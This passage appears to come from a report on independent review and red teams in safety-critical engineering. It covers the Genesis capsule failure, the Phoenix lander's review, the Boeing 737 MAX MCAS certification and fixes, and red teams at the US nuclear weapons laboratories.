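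According to NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report*, the red team's chairman wrote a plan, which JPL's senior managers approved, and formed 11 focus groups. Their task included evaluating the design, construction and testing of the spacecraft and its return capsule. In June 2000 the groups read material for two days, met the project's engineers for a day or a day and a half, and spent another day writing. The Systems Management Office kept the review short to avoid delaying the project.

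The red team reported to the project's managers at JPL and Lockheed Martin. It could identify actions, but its procedures did not require anyone to complete them. Even so, NASA gave the project another $17 million, partly to respond to the red team's findings and partly to pay for an unrelated six-month launch delay.

### Genesis: switches the wrong way round

Genesis collected solar wind particles, and its capsule returned to Earth on 8 September 2004. The capsule's parachutes did not open, and it hit the Utah desert at 193 mph. Scientists recovered enough of the samples that the board expected the mission to meet most of its goals.

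The parachutes depended on four small switches that responded to deceleration. As the air slowed the capsule, a weight inside each switch was meant to compress a spring. At three times the force of gravity, the weight would touch a contact and arm a timer. When the deceleration fell below that level, the contact would break and start the timer, which would fire the first parachute 5.7 seconds later. But the switches faced the wrong way, so the weights could not compress their springs.

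Either of the capsule's two electronics boxes could open the parachutes, but both had the same error. Technicians had installed the switches as the drawings showed, and tests after the crash indicated that correctly mounted switches would have worked. An FMEA could easily miss a working switch that was mounted incorrectly.

The electronics came from Stardust, an earlier mission with a similar capsule. Genesis needed more circuit cards, so engineers rotated them 90 degrees, divided them between two boxes and moved the switches to a different card. Lockheed Martin normally held an "inheritance review" when it reused hardware, but it held none here because the design had changed too much to count as inherited. Yet many engineers still treated the parachute circuit as a Stardust design that needed less scrutiny than a new one.

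Engineers had planned to spin the electronics in a centrifuge, which would have shown that the switches faced the wrong way. The electronics were four months late, and the project dropped the test. Two checks took its place:

- Someone lifted the box quickly by hand to see whether the switches made contact. This tested the wiring but did not check which way the switches faced.
- The engineer responsible for the electronics compared the drawings with Stardust's and wrongly concluded that the switches faced the right way. He was an electrical engineer with too little experience of complex mechanical drawings.

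Managers learned of the change from one line in a presentation, which ended "moved to unit test; separate test not required." They assumed that the hand-lift test checked the direction of the switches, and nobody recalled any discussion of it. A critic could have cast doubt on this assumption by asking what the test measured.

### Why the red team did not ask

The red team's electrical power group reviewed the capsule's electronics in June 2000. It focused on whether the switches would carry power to the parachute circuit, and much less on which way they faced. When its members heard that the circuit used an inherited design, they thought a fault unlikely and did not review the design or how engineers had verified it.

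A second round in October added a group for entry, descent and landing, which concentrated almost entirely on aerodynamics. This group noted that it should review the parachute circuit with the avionics group, but the two never did so. The project used its extra time for more tests of the whole system, which bypassed the switches. According to the board's diagram of causes, the red team also focused on problems the project had identified instead of searching for unknown ones.

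NASA's board blamed the short review and the chairman's management of the groups. More time alone might not have helped, since the power group had decided that the circuit did not need checking and the October round missed it too. Requiring somebody to complete each action would have taken little effort, and would at least have brought two groups together to look at the circuit.

The board went further and advised NASA not to rely routinely on separate red teams for design reviews. It argued that red teams rarely get enough time to understand a project, so their impact is "typically small or negative". It preferred an independent team that follows a project throughout its life. Its advice against red teams is a strong conclusion to draw from Genesis, where the ordinary reviews had done no better. The main design review of the capsule's electronics lasted four hours, and Lockheed Martin's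 own chief systems engineer chaired it. The board also wanted those ordinary reviews to become much more thorough.

### Heritage in place of evidence

Many of the Genesis project's leaders, and people on its red team, believed that inherited hardware needed less review and testing. This belief was a norm, because it determined how much evidence they considered enough. Engineers copied Stardust's parachute-release requirement, which did not show the direction of the deceleration, and reused its circuit diagrams, which did not indicate that the direction of the switches mattered.

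The norm also affected the budget. NASA, JPL and Lockheed Martin accepted a financial reserve of only 11 per cent because they thought the design was inherited. Up to the start of final assembly, Lockheed Martin used 26 per cent less systems engineering labour on Genesis than it had on Stardust, although the Genesis capsule was more complex.

Heritage was even weaker evidence for Genesis than 30 years of flying had been for the Nimrod. The parachute circuit inherited from Stardust had passed a centrifuge test but had never been used in a landing, because Stardust's capsule did not return until more than a year after Genesis crashed. The board's chairman, Michael Ryschkewitsch, told NASA (2013) that some of the Genesis team understood that even this heritage no longer applied once the electronics had been repackaged, while others did not.

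The board recommended that inherited hardware get the same level of review as new designs. New missions almost always require some changes, and the original designer is seldom available to explain what must stay the same. The board accepted that reuse can save design work and thought the extra cost of review would be small, because the drawings and analyses already exist.

### Phoenix: believers and sceptics on one team

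NASA had built most of the Phoenix spacecraft for a 2001 Mars landing, which it cancelled after losing Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft of similar design. A member of the Phoenix team told PBS that inheriting so much put the mission far ahead of one designed from scratch.

Review boards had left 42 actions to correct presumed weaknesses in the older landers. In *Working with a Team of Zealots & Skeptics* (Goldstein, 2013), the project manager, Barry Goldstein, recalls telling the landing team at its first meeting, in autumn 2003, that he would recommend against launching if they completed only those 42. He said this partly for effect, but he also believed there were more faults to find.

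The team deliberately combined "zealots", who had developed the 1998 landing system and blamed its failure on tight budgets, with "skeptics", who had no attachment to the design and questioned every assumption. JPL's engineers worked alongside Lockheed Martin's as developers, so the skeptics could see tests and analyses in progress and talk to the people who knew the system best.

They found more than a dozen further problems with the landing system. One involved the connectors that carried power and signals between the lander's entry capsule and the cruise stage, which supports it on the way to Mars. The connectors had to pull apart before entry, but tests showed too little safety margin at the expected temperatures. The team increased the clearance inside the connectors and added heaters so that shrinkage in the cold would not reduce the margin further.

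An analysis for planetary protection, which aims to keep spacecraft from contaminating other planets, revealed another problem. Even if no part failed, some pieces of the discarded cruise stage would survive entry, fly behind the capsule and might catch up with it. The team changed the sequence so that the capsule separated before turning to its entry position, which moved it sideways from the debris. According to JPL's timeline, Mars Polar Lander had turned before separating, so it may have faced the same danger.

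The descent engines also needed work. They fired in rapid pulses, and Mars Polar Lander's engineers had relied on models of the pulses' effects without thoroughly validating them. *Phoenix Mars Lander*, an article on the preparations, reports that the pulses shook the whole spacecraft. Goldstein mentions structural changes, made because earlier analysis had underestimated the loads, and corrections for the landing radar.

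Lockheed Martin's programme manager, Edward Sedivy, says in *Detailed Look at the Next Mars Lander* that nobody fully appreciated at the start how much work it would take to understand the inherited designs.

### Why the Phoenix search found more

| | Mars Polar Lander red team (1999) | Genesis red team (2000) | Phoenix landing team (2003–2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | At most two months, during the flight | About three days of reading and meetings in June, then another round in October | Nearly four years before launch |
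| Material | Unfinished work, earlier recommendations and the experts' fault-tree study | Project documents and short meetings | Hardware, new tests and analyses, and the original designers |
| Attitude to earlier answers | Checked whether the project had completed its actions | The power group accepted heritage as a reason not to look | Treated the 42 known actions as a minimum |
| Result | Did not prevent the software fault | Missed the reversed switches | Found and corrected over a dozen further problems |

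Time mattered partly because it let the Phoenix team test hardware. Reading the connector's specification would probably not have revealed its narrow margin in the cold. In the Genesis investigation, inspectors also learned from examining hardware. They found that one of the recovered boxes had flown without a resistor in the circuit that timed a later step in the parachute sequence. Earlier tests had missed this because the circuit could work or fail unpredictably without the resistor. The other box provided a backup.

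The evidence from Phoenix is limited because Goldstein is describing his own project after it succeeded, and nobody knows whether any of the faults would have caused a crash. Phoenix also began with knowledge of problems that two investigations had found, which Mars Polar Lander did not have.

The skeptics were not strictly independent, since they helped develop the lander and wanted it to succeed. This could have made them reluctant to raise an expensive problem late in the project. But working on the lander also gave them access that the Genesis red team lacked, and their manager had said at the first meeting that he was prepared to recommend against launching.

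## Boeing 737 MAX: an untested assumption about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX was also an inherited design, the fourth generation of an airliner first certified in 1967. One crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software that Boeing had added to the MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had considered that this software might act when it should not, but assumed that pilots would quickly counteract it.

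### How one sensor could push the nose down

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. At a high "angle of attack" (the angle at which the wing meets the air), the control column became easier to pull than US regulations allow. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the flight control software. If the angle of attack passed a threshold while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. According to FAA (2022), a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the stabilizer moved by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second. A full push therefore took about nine seconds.

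MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so a false high reading from that sensor could activate it in ordinary flight. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabilizer. But using the switches reset MCAS, and five seconds after the pilot released them, it pushed the nose down again. Each push started from the stabilizer's current position, so several could add up to more than the pilots could counter by pulling on the control column.

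The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes both flights using data from their recorders. On Lion Air Flight 610, the left sensor, miscalibrated during an earlier repair, read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Over about six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots trimmed it back up each time, but did not fully undo the last few pushes.

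The false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's, which produced two more alerts. A message that the two sensors disagreed might have helped the pilots identify the cause, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the left sensor read about 59 degrees higher than the right. After MCAS pushed the nose down a second time, the crew switched off the stabilizer's electric motor, as the FAA had told pilots to do after the first crash. This disabled MCAS, but the stabilizer was still tilted nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. Judging from the data, the motor was on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

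### The original safety assessment

Boeing sorted possible failures into four classes: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Failures in the more severe classes have to be less likely. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", meaning it should be rare and might reduce control or increase the crew's workload.

For some less common flying conditions, the rating was "hazardous", which required a probability of at most one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by one in a thousand because aircraft would seldom be in those conditions. With this factor, a failure with a probability of one in ten thousand could meet the limit. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), objects that the factor came from FAA guidance on choosing flight tests. Using it to meet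 a safety limit was not standard industry practice.

Boeing checked its ratings with pilots in an engineering simulator. The engineers moved the stabilizer at the same speed and for the same time as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose going down. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement, whatever had caused it. The tests therefore did not include a false sensor reading, or the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts that would have come with it. The NTSB's account does not mention any test of repeated MCAS activation.

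This was a reasonable way to test whether a pilot who notices the stabilizer moving can counter it. It did not test whether pilots would notice the movement promptly and know which procedure to use while dealing with several other warnings.

#### The extension to low speeds

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. During flight testing, Boeing found that the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 it decided to extend MCAS to low speeds. Because the stabilizer has less effect at low speed, MCAS has to move it further, up to 2.5 degrees.

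Boeing did reconsider the hazard. Pilots evaluated the change in a motion simulator, and the hazard ratings stayed the same. But JATR found that nobody had updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension, so a critic who read only those documents would have been examining the older version. The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, asked whether poor communication had contributed to the failure to consider what could go wrong when MCAS changed from "a relatively benign system" to "a much more aggressive system".

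### Which assumptions were norms

Boeing told the NTSB that its assumptions about pilots followed FAA guidance and that it used them for all its aircraft. This is largely true, but Boeing also made its own choices about how to apply them.

| Assumption or choice | Where it came from | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots will immediately relieve heavy control forces by re-trimming. | FAA flight test guide | The accident crews did not respond as expected. |
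| Pilots will respond within four seconds. | FAA guidance for test pilots, which Boeing used as a design assumption | Test pilots know what is about to fail. |
| The rarity of a flying condition can help meet a probability limit. | FAA guidance for choosing flight tests, which Boeing used for another purpose | It allowed a much higher failure rate. |
| Pilots will recognise the movement as a runaway stabilizer and follow that procedure. | Boeing's conclusion | Other alerts pointed to other procedures. |
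| Simulator tests can ignore the cause of the movement. | Boeing's choice | The tests left out the other effects of a bad sensor. |
| MCAS does not need assessment under a newer rule on equipment that crews use. | Boeing's choice | Nobody designed human-factors tests for MCAS. |

The four seconds were one second to recognise a problem and three to react. In that time MCAS would move the stabilizer by 4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees, which a pilot should have been able to overcome easily. But if the pilot did nothing for nine seconds, the stabilizer would move more than twice as far. Even a prompt response did not end the problem, because trimming back reset MCAS, so it could activate again. As with the Norwegian risk figures, the result depended heavily on an assumption that could easily be wrong.

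JATR found no studies to support the FAA's times. The three-second figure went back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. FAA studies of general aviation pilots had found that some took many seconds, or minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study found that working airline pilots also took much longer than the times in the guidance, even when they expected the event. Manufacturers could use the usual figure without defending it, because they had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

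Boeing may also have had evidence that slow responses were dangerous. The record of a U.S. House hearing lists a slide with the description "10 seconds catastrophic", based on a Boeing "Coordination Sheet" about MCAS.

Under the FAA's guidance, a manufacturer could assume that pilots would respond correctly, partly because it also had to show that its controls and warnings minimised crew errors. Boeing relied on the assumption without evaluating all the warnings that could accompany an MCAS failure, and the FAA accepted the result. It would therefore be unfair to blame only the norm of assuming correct responses or only Boeing.

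### What the outside reviewers found

The FAA set up JATR in 2019. Besides Hart, it had 28 members from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions. None of the FAA's members had worked on certifying the MAX. The panel met for four weeks in total, questioned FAA and Boeing staff, spent two weeks on documents held by Boeing and tried the simulator. It had considerably more access than the Genesis red team, but it started work after two MAX aircraft had already crashed. The panel could only make recommendations, and its members did not have to agree on them.

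The panel's central finding is that nobody had presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Its description was scattered across revisions of documents for the older 737, and different groups at the FAA heard about different parts. The FAA at first kept the approval of MCAS-related safety documents for itself, but later delegated it to a unit of Boeing employees who act on the FAA's behalf, some of whom reportedly came under undue pressure. Information about MCAS was also removed from the draft crew manual during certification, so the FAA board responsible for pilot training did not fully know what the system did.

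The JATR panel thinks the FAA would probably have asked for a special analysis if its engineers had known the details of MCAS. The system used the stabilizer, which normally trims the aircraft, to change how heavy the column felt. The panel thinks the analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that the column controls. This judgement is made with hindsight, but it is plausible because the way MCAS used the stabilizer directly raises the question of whether it could do this.

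The NTSB focused on the pilots' responses. It compared the two accident flights with the Lion Air flight just before the first crash, when another crew had the same problem on the same aircraft and landed safely. All three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. In a press release, the NTSB stressed that it was not analysing the pilots' actions.

Its seven recommendations ask the FAA to do roughly three things:

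- Make Boeing, and then other manufacturers, consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond at once. The FAA should also tell foreign regulators about the problem.
- Develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and write them into the rules.
- Set standards for systems that tell pilots which problem to deal with first, and then require such systems.

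A joint study by the FAA and industry had already concluded in 2002 that existing ways of assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

### Why the analysis missed the hazard

Each accident began with a single failure, which an analysis of one failure at a time can cover, but Boeing had traced only some of that failure's effects. The stabilizer assessment covered the stabilizer's movement, but the same bad sensor also shook the control column and corrupted the instrument readings. An FMEA that follows each effect separately can rate every one as manageable, even though the crew has to deal with all of them at once.

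The repeated pushes made this much worse. The FAA later concluded that they contributed most to the crews' workload, and that loss of control was the only effect that prevented a safe landing. An STPA would have been a natural way to look for this hazard, because it treats the pilots and MCAS as two controllers of the same stabilizer. An analyst could have asked what MCAS would do after a pilot overrode it while the sensor was still wrong. But a careful FMEA or fault tree could have included that question too, and Boeing's later integrated assessment used both methods.

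### The simulator tests of June 2019

In June 2019, while Boeing was correcting MCAS, the FAA tested what would happen if the flight control computer malfunctioned. *Newly stringent tests spur major software change for 737 Max* (Gates, 2019) describes the tests, based on interviews with people at the FAA and Boeing, most of them anonymous. Cosmic rays can occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. The testers prepared 33 scenarios, each with five bits flipped at once, and treated the five flips as one fault. They chose combinations that would produce emergencies similar to those in the two crashes.

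In one scenario, the first flipped bit made the computer treat MCAS as active when it was not. This disabled switches in the control column that normally stop the stabilizer when a pilot pulls the other way. Another bit made the stabilizer push the nose down, and the remaining three added complications. The test did not involve MCAS itself, but it reproduced much of what the accident crews had faced.

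Three FAA pilots flew the scenario. Two were engineering test pilots, and the third came from a group whose pilots usually have airline experience. All three recovered the first time by following the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, but they thought the recovery had taken too long. When they flew the scenario again and deliberately let the fault run before responding, the third pilot lost the aircraft.

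Boeing had rated the fault as "major", on the grounds that a crew could deal with it. The FAA changed the rating to "catastrophic", two classes higher. FAA regulations do not allow any single fault to have a catastrophic result, so Boeing had to remove the danger however unlikely it was. The Air Current quotes Boeing as saying that it agreed with the FAA's decision. (The same article blames an overloaded microprocessor for slowing the pilots' trim switches, but Gates's source calls such accounts inaccurate.)

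There are reasons to question whether the test was fair. The fault had never occurred in 200 million flight hours with the same computer on older 737s, and Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, told Gates that he could not imagine it happening in reality. The testers also chose to treat five changes as one fault, although five independent changes at once would be far less likely than one. One loss among three pilots is too little data to estimate how often airline crews would fail, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 90 per cent.

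But the FAA wanted to know whether the aircraft was safe only because pilots responded quickly, and it did not need a precise rate to find out. The second run showed that safety did depend on a quick response. The important change was varying the response time instead of assuming it. One of Gates's sources attributed the discovery to "a different set of eyes, asking a different set of questions", although two crashes had also made it much clearer which questions to ask.

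### The redesign and how the FAA tested it

Until then, the two flight control computers had taken turns controlling these functions, one per flight. Boeing chose to have the computers compare their commands to the stabilizer, a larger change than the alternative of adding a check inside each one. If they disagree for a total of one second, the software blocks the faulty computer's commands. Airlines may no longer fly passengers with one of the computers out of service.

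Boeing also changed MCAS to compare both sensors and shut down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. The differences on the accident flights, 20 and 59 degrees, were well above that limit. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it must leave the pilots enough control to fly level using the column alone.

Boeing had hoped for approval by October 2019. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022), tests of failures in the two-computer software continued until 13 August 2020. The FAA approved the changes that November, after its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review.

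Under the new norm, safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The FAA and Boeing tested the design with four airline crews, each of which faced at least four of seven scenarios, including a sensor that broke off during take-off and a computer that sent false trim commands. Four crews are too few to reveal rare mistakes, but this matters less now that the design gives pilots more time.

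The FAA's wider review also found a problem unrelated to the crashes. Some of the stabilizer's wires ran too close together to meet a 2007 rule, so a short circuit might have created a hazard. Boeing rerouted them in 12 places.

#### An independent board and a proposed fix

The FAA also appointed a Technical Advisory Board. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes it as an independent team of safety, systems and flight test experts. Its FAA members had not worked on the original certification, and other members came from NASA, the US Air Force and a government transport research centre. The board reviewed documents, used the simulator and gave Boeing and the FAA 11 actions to complete before the MAX could return to service. These included fixing the computer fault and explaining an error in a fault tree. The board closed each action only after accepting the response,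 so its findings were harder to ignore than those of the Genesis red team.

The board also considered a proposal from foreign regulators to let pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. It agreed that reducing false alarms was desirable, but wanted test data. Before anyone relied on the assumption that pilots could do this, FAA pilots tested it in 42 simulator cases. They could reach the breaker only by loosening their harnesses, and one had to leave his seat. In one case, a pilot pulled the wrong breaker, which silenced the shaker but caused other problems that were hard to spot. The FAA rejected the idea for its own procedures.

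### Replies and later rules

Koenig and Krisher report in *Safety board* that, after the crashes, Boeing said pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a long-standing procedure. The best evidence for this is the earlier Lion Air flight, whose crew switched off the stabilizer motor and landed. The FAA also initially concluded that an average crew could work out what was wrong. But the crew on the earlier flight acted only after several nose-down pushes, turned the motor back on once and worked through three checklists. One success is also weak support for relying on every crew, and the Ethiopian crash showed that switching off the motor might not be enough if the aircraft was already badly out of trim.

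In its public review of the MAX, the FAA commented on each of the NTSB's recommendations. It said it had reviewed the severity classes of MAX failures that involve alerts and a response from the pilots, and that its final evaluation would include the crew's workload under the revised procedures. It was still planning how to assess other aircraft, and it would consider the proposals for new methods and standards as part of a broader research plan.

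Congress went further in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act directed the FAA to require manufacturers to assess the safety of significant design changes, taking realistic pilot response times into account, and to update the assessments when the design changes again. These requirements address the four-second assumption and the outdated MCAS documents.

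In August 2024 the FAA rewrote section 25.1309, its main rule on system safety assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) had called for this in 2019, complaining that delays let manufacturers use "geriatric guidance". The new text explicitly requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. It does not specify how many seconds a pilot needs to respond to a failure, so manufacturers must still justify their estimates and regulators must judge them.

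According to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*, a government committee that reviewed the MAX's certification had also urged the FAA to require manufacturers to run safety management systems, as airlines already must. These systems are formal arrangements for finding and controlling risks across a company. The FAA began work on such a rule in 2014 and finished it in 2024.

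## US nuclear weapons laboratories: red teams required by law

The laboratories that look after US nuclear weapons can't check their assumptions in the most direct way, by detonating a weapon, because the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Its last test, on 23 September that year, was its 1,030th (Wallace, 2018, *Developing the Annual Assessment*). The weapons are now decades old, and their materials change with age.

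In 1995 President Clinton announced support for a treaty banning all nuclear tests and ordered a yearly report on whether the weapons remained safe and reliable without testing. If the Secretaries of Energy and Defense told the president that a test was critical to confidence in a weapon, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the moratorium on testing and the yearly assessment continued. Congress then required by law both the assessment and red teams to challenge it, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

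### What the laboratories assess

Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the part of a weapon that produces the nuclear explosion. Sandia designs most of the other parts, such as those that arm and fire the weapon. Every year, the laboratories responsible for each type of weapon report on its safety, reliability and performance, and on whether they need a nuclear test to settle any doubt.

These reports work much like safety cases, except that they also cover whether the weapon would explode as intended. Staff gather evidence by taking apart, inspecting and testing randomly chosen weapons. Physicists also simulate explosions and compare the results with data from old tests. Inspections sometimes fall behind, and the reports must describe any backlog and how it affects the assessment.

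### Margins and uncertainties

Los Alamos and Livermore use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. They keep a "watch list" of the factors that matter most to whether a weapon works. For each factor, they calculate the margin, the distance between its expected value and the point of failure. They also estimate the uncertainty in that calculation. The margin should be sufficiently larger than the uncertainty.

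In an invented example, one stage of a device must deliver at least 100 units of energy for the next stage to work. A simulation predicts 118 units, give or take 6. The margin of 18 units is three times the uncertainty, which looks comfortable.

A second team builds its own model from the same data and predicts 106 units. The two predictions differ by 12, twice the uncertainty that the first team allowed. If 12 is a fairer estimate of the uncertainty, the margin is only 1.5 times the uncertainty. Suppose the energy falls by one unit a year as the device ages. The margin would shrink to the size of the uncertainty in 12 years if the uncertainty is 6, but in only 6 years if it is 12.

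The second team has given the owners a reason to look for a fault in the device sooner, though it has not found one itself. An estimate of uncertainty covers only the errors that its authors thought of, so a critic might do better to question the uncertainty of 6 than the 118. A norm sets how much larger the margin should be than the uncertainty.

### What the law says

The current law, *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* (U.S. Code, Title 10, section 6117), requires the head of each laboratory to set up at least one red team that includes experts from both of the other laboratories. The team must review and challenge the laboratory's assessment and report its findings and recommendations to the head of the laboratory.

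Each laboratory head must summarise and discuss these findings in a report due by 1 December. The report must also identify anything that makes it harder for the head to assess the weapons accurately. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense must send the reports to the president "without change" by 1 February, and the president must forward them to Congress by 15 March. If the president does not, the laboratory heads must brief the congressional defence committees themselves.

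The law does not require anyone to act on a red team's finding, but a laboratory head who rejects one must discuss it in a document that goes to Congress and that nobody higher up may edit. NASA's red team for Genesis had no such protection. The main weakness is that Congress is entitled only to the head's summary of the findings, so a head could understate an awkward finding.

Congress first required red teams in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2003. The act for fiscal year 2010 allowed the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, to add separate "dual validation teams" (Shalles 2020, *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process*). In 2025 Congress repealed the section of Title 50 of the U.S. Code that contained these rules and moved its provisions to Title 10, keeping the same wording on both kinds of team.

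### How the red teams work

Laboratory officials told GAO in 2006 that nobody restricted what the red teams did. Red team members could interview employees without telling managers in advance, so managers could not prepare the answers. Some members were retired employees, and people at the laboratories considered them more independent, presumably because they no longer had a career to protect.

The red teams had no budgets of their own and could not run experiments or gather data. They could only question the people responsible for the assessment and make recommendations to the laboratory's director. At Los Alamos, the director and senior weapons managers saw the findings. Livermore and Sandia shared theirs more widely with staff, so people who knew of related problems were probably more likely to hear about them.

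According to Shalles, the director of Los Alamos formally appoints the red team each February. Its members read the reports in draft, while they can still be changed, interview managers and staff, and attend the director's briefings. They deliver a written report in August, and the director signs the laboratory's assessment by the end of September. The reports they review only summarise existing work, so the members have to rely on interviews to learn what the summaries leave out.

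The red teams are not strictly independent. The Los Alamos team includes experts from Los Alamos, a retired designer may have worked on the weapon under review, and the team reports to the head of the laboratory it is criticising. But an expert from Livermore uses different methods and has little reason to defend a Los Alamos calculation.

The direction of any bias in a laboratory's reports is also unclear. NNSA tells the laboratories not to use these reports to promote particular upgrades or new facilities, which suggests that a laboratory can gain from describing a problem as well as from hiding one.

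### Validation teams, which can do their own calculations

A validation team does much of the work that a red team can't. By law, its members must come from the design laboratory that is not responsible for the warhead, and they have access to all the data from inspections and old nuclear tests. They must do their own calculations and "pursue independent experiments".

| | Red team | Validation team |
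|---|---|---|
| Does the law require it? | Yes, at all three laboratories | No, NNSA may set one up |
| Members | Must include experts from both of the other laboratories | Experts from the other design laboratory |
| Subject | The laboratory's assessment, and any validation team's work | The condition of a particular warhead |
| Method | Reads drafts and questions staff | Makes its own calculations and pursues its own experiments |
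| Who hears the results first | The laboratory's head and, at Los Alamos, its weapons managers | At Los Alamos, the technical staff, then the deputy director and director |

The laboratories now call these groups Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Teams. In 2020 Livermore had four teams assessing Los Alamos weapons, one each for the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads. The teams gave the Los Alamos technical staff a preliminary report in April and briefed the director in August.

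The laboratories use a second model because no simulation represents a nuclear explosion perfectly. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) explains that Los Alamos and Livermore use different computer codes and different descriptions of how plutonium behaves. The laboratories tend to trust results that are similar despite these different assumptions, and they work out why when results differ. The models have to stay different for this to work, because two teams that use the same code could agree and both be wrong. Some observers worry that the laboratories are losing their independence as staff move between them and the government encourages them to share codes.

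In an earlier and more extensive exercise, two separate teams began reviewing the W76 warhead in 1996 and 1997. They spent several years examining its design, test history and inspection records. The laboratories replaced this approach with smaller reviews that they found less cumbersome.

How people deliver criticism also seems to matter. The validation teams report privately to a director, and no funding decision depends on the result. In a competition to design a new warhead, by contrast, two teams criticised each other's designs at a large meeting attended by officials from the Department of Defense and NNSA. They found real improvements to both designs, but people at the laboratories still resented the experience in 2015.

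### What peer review has found

Congress ordered the National Academies' study in its defence act for fiscal year 2013. The committee found that each laboratory took part in about 800 reviews a year of weapons and weapons science, about half of them entirely internal.

The clearest example of an outsider's value comes from Sandia, whose own reviewers missed an error in the mathematics behind a safety signal in a system for arming and firing a weapon. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found the error, and the US Air Force made changes to reduce the problem. In another case, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much plutonium ageing mattered. Someone who knew about nuclear fuel but had no weapons experience suggested a better way to study it, and both laboratories adopted the method.

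Other findings had less effect. Internal reviewers found a deteriorating part, but the production team did not completely fix it. One explanation the committee heard was that a more rigorous review might have convinced the team to spend the money. In other cases the Air Force or Navy did not carry out the reviewers' recommendations, perhaps because of cost.

The committee judged peer review at the laboratories to be "healthy and robust". It found few cases where a review had led to a major change of course, and attributed this partly to the quality of the designers. It also thought the most important benefit of a review might come from preparing for it, because designers who recalculate everything for an expert audience often find their own mistakes. This is plausible but hard to measure, and it would be true of almost any demanding review.

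The National Academies committee looked for problems that peer review had missed and reported no clear examples. This is limited evidence that peer review works, because without nuclear tests a fault that every reviewer missed might never be found, and many of the committee's examples came from the laboratories. Several in-house reviewers missed the error at Sandia before the British reviewer caught it. The committee concludes that panels made up only of insiders may overlook subtle weaknesses.

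The committee doesn't credit a red team with any of these findings, so its evidence supports using outside reviewers in general more than it supports the red teams that the law requires. The committee also argues that nuclear tests would have revealed few, if any, of these problems. A test shows whether a weapon works that day, but it doesn't easily show why, or how the weapon will behave as it ages.

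### What classification hides

The law requires the yearly reports to go to the president and Congress "in classified form only". The public can learn who sits on a red team and when it reports, but not which claims it disputed or whether the director agreed. Wallace wrote in 2018 that he signed his assessment "confidently" after his red team and Livermore's teams had briefed him, but he did not mention anything they had found.

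GAO's *Technical Exceptions and Limitations Do Not Constrain DOD's Planning and Operations* (2023) counts 90 known exceptions and limitations across the stockpile. An exception is a feature that does not meet one of the military's requirements. A limitation is a feature that meets the requirements but significantly affects how people can store, handle or use the weapon. Thirty of the 90 were safety exceptions. Officials said that none was serious enough to withdraw a weapon, and that the Department of Defense had accepted some because they concerned unlikely situations. The details for each weapon are in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot judge whether the likelihood of those situations has been underestimated, as it was for the gas fire on Piper Alpha.

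People with security clearance can see more. According to GAO, the 2005 summary for the president and Congress recorded a disagreement between the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore about whether their scientific tools were adequate. The directors also disagreed with the head of US Strategic Command, which plans the use of these weapons, about the long-term need for nuclear tests. At least some disagreements therefore reach the president and Congress, although these were between senior officials rather than between a red team and its director.

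### Independent challenge at British nuclear sites

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates nuclear sites, including power stations and some defence sites. It expects each operator to have its own permanent critics. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) tells inspectors what to look for but does not set legal requirements for operators.

Under this guidance, challenging a decision means questioning it and requiring an explanation or justification. Independence means freedom from conditions that could bias a person's work. An independent critic is competent, has no stake in the decision, took no part in making it, and has no direct management responsibility for the activity. A retired weapons designer might fail this test, as might a red team member who works for the laboratory under review.

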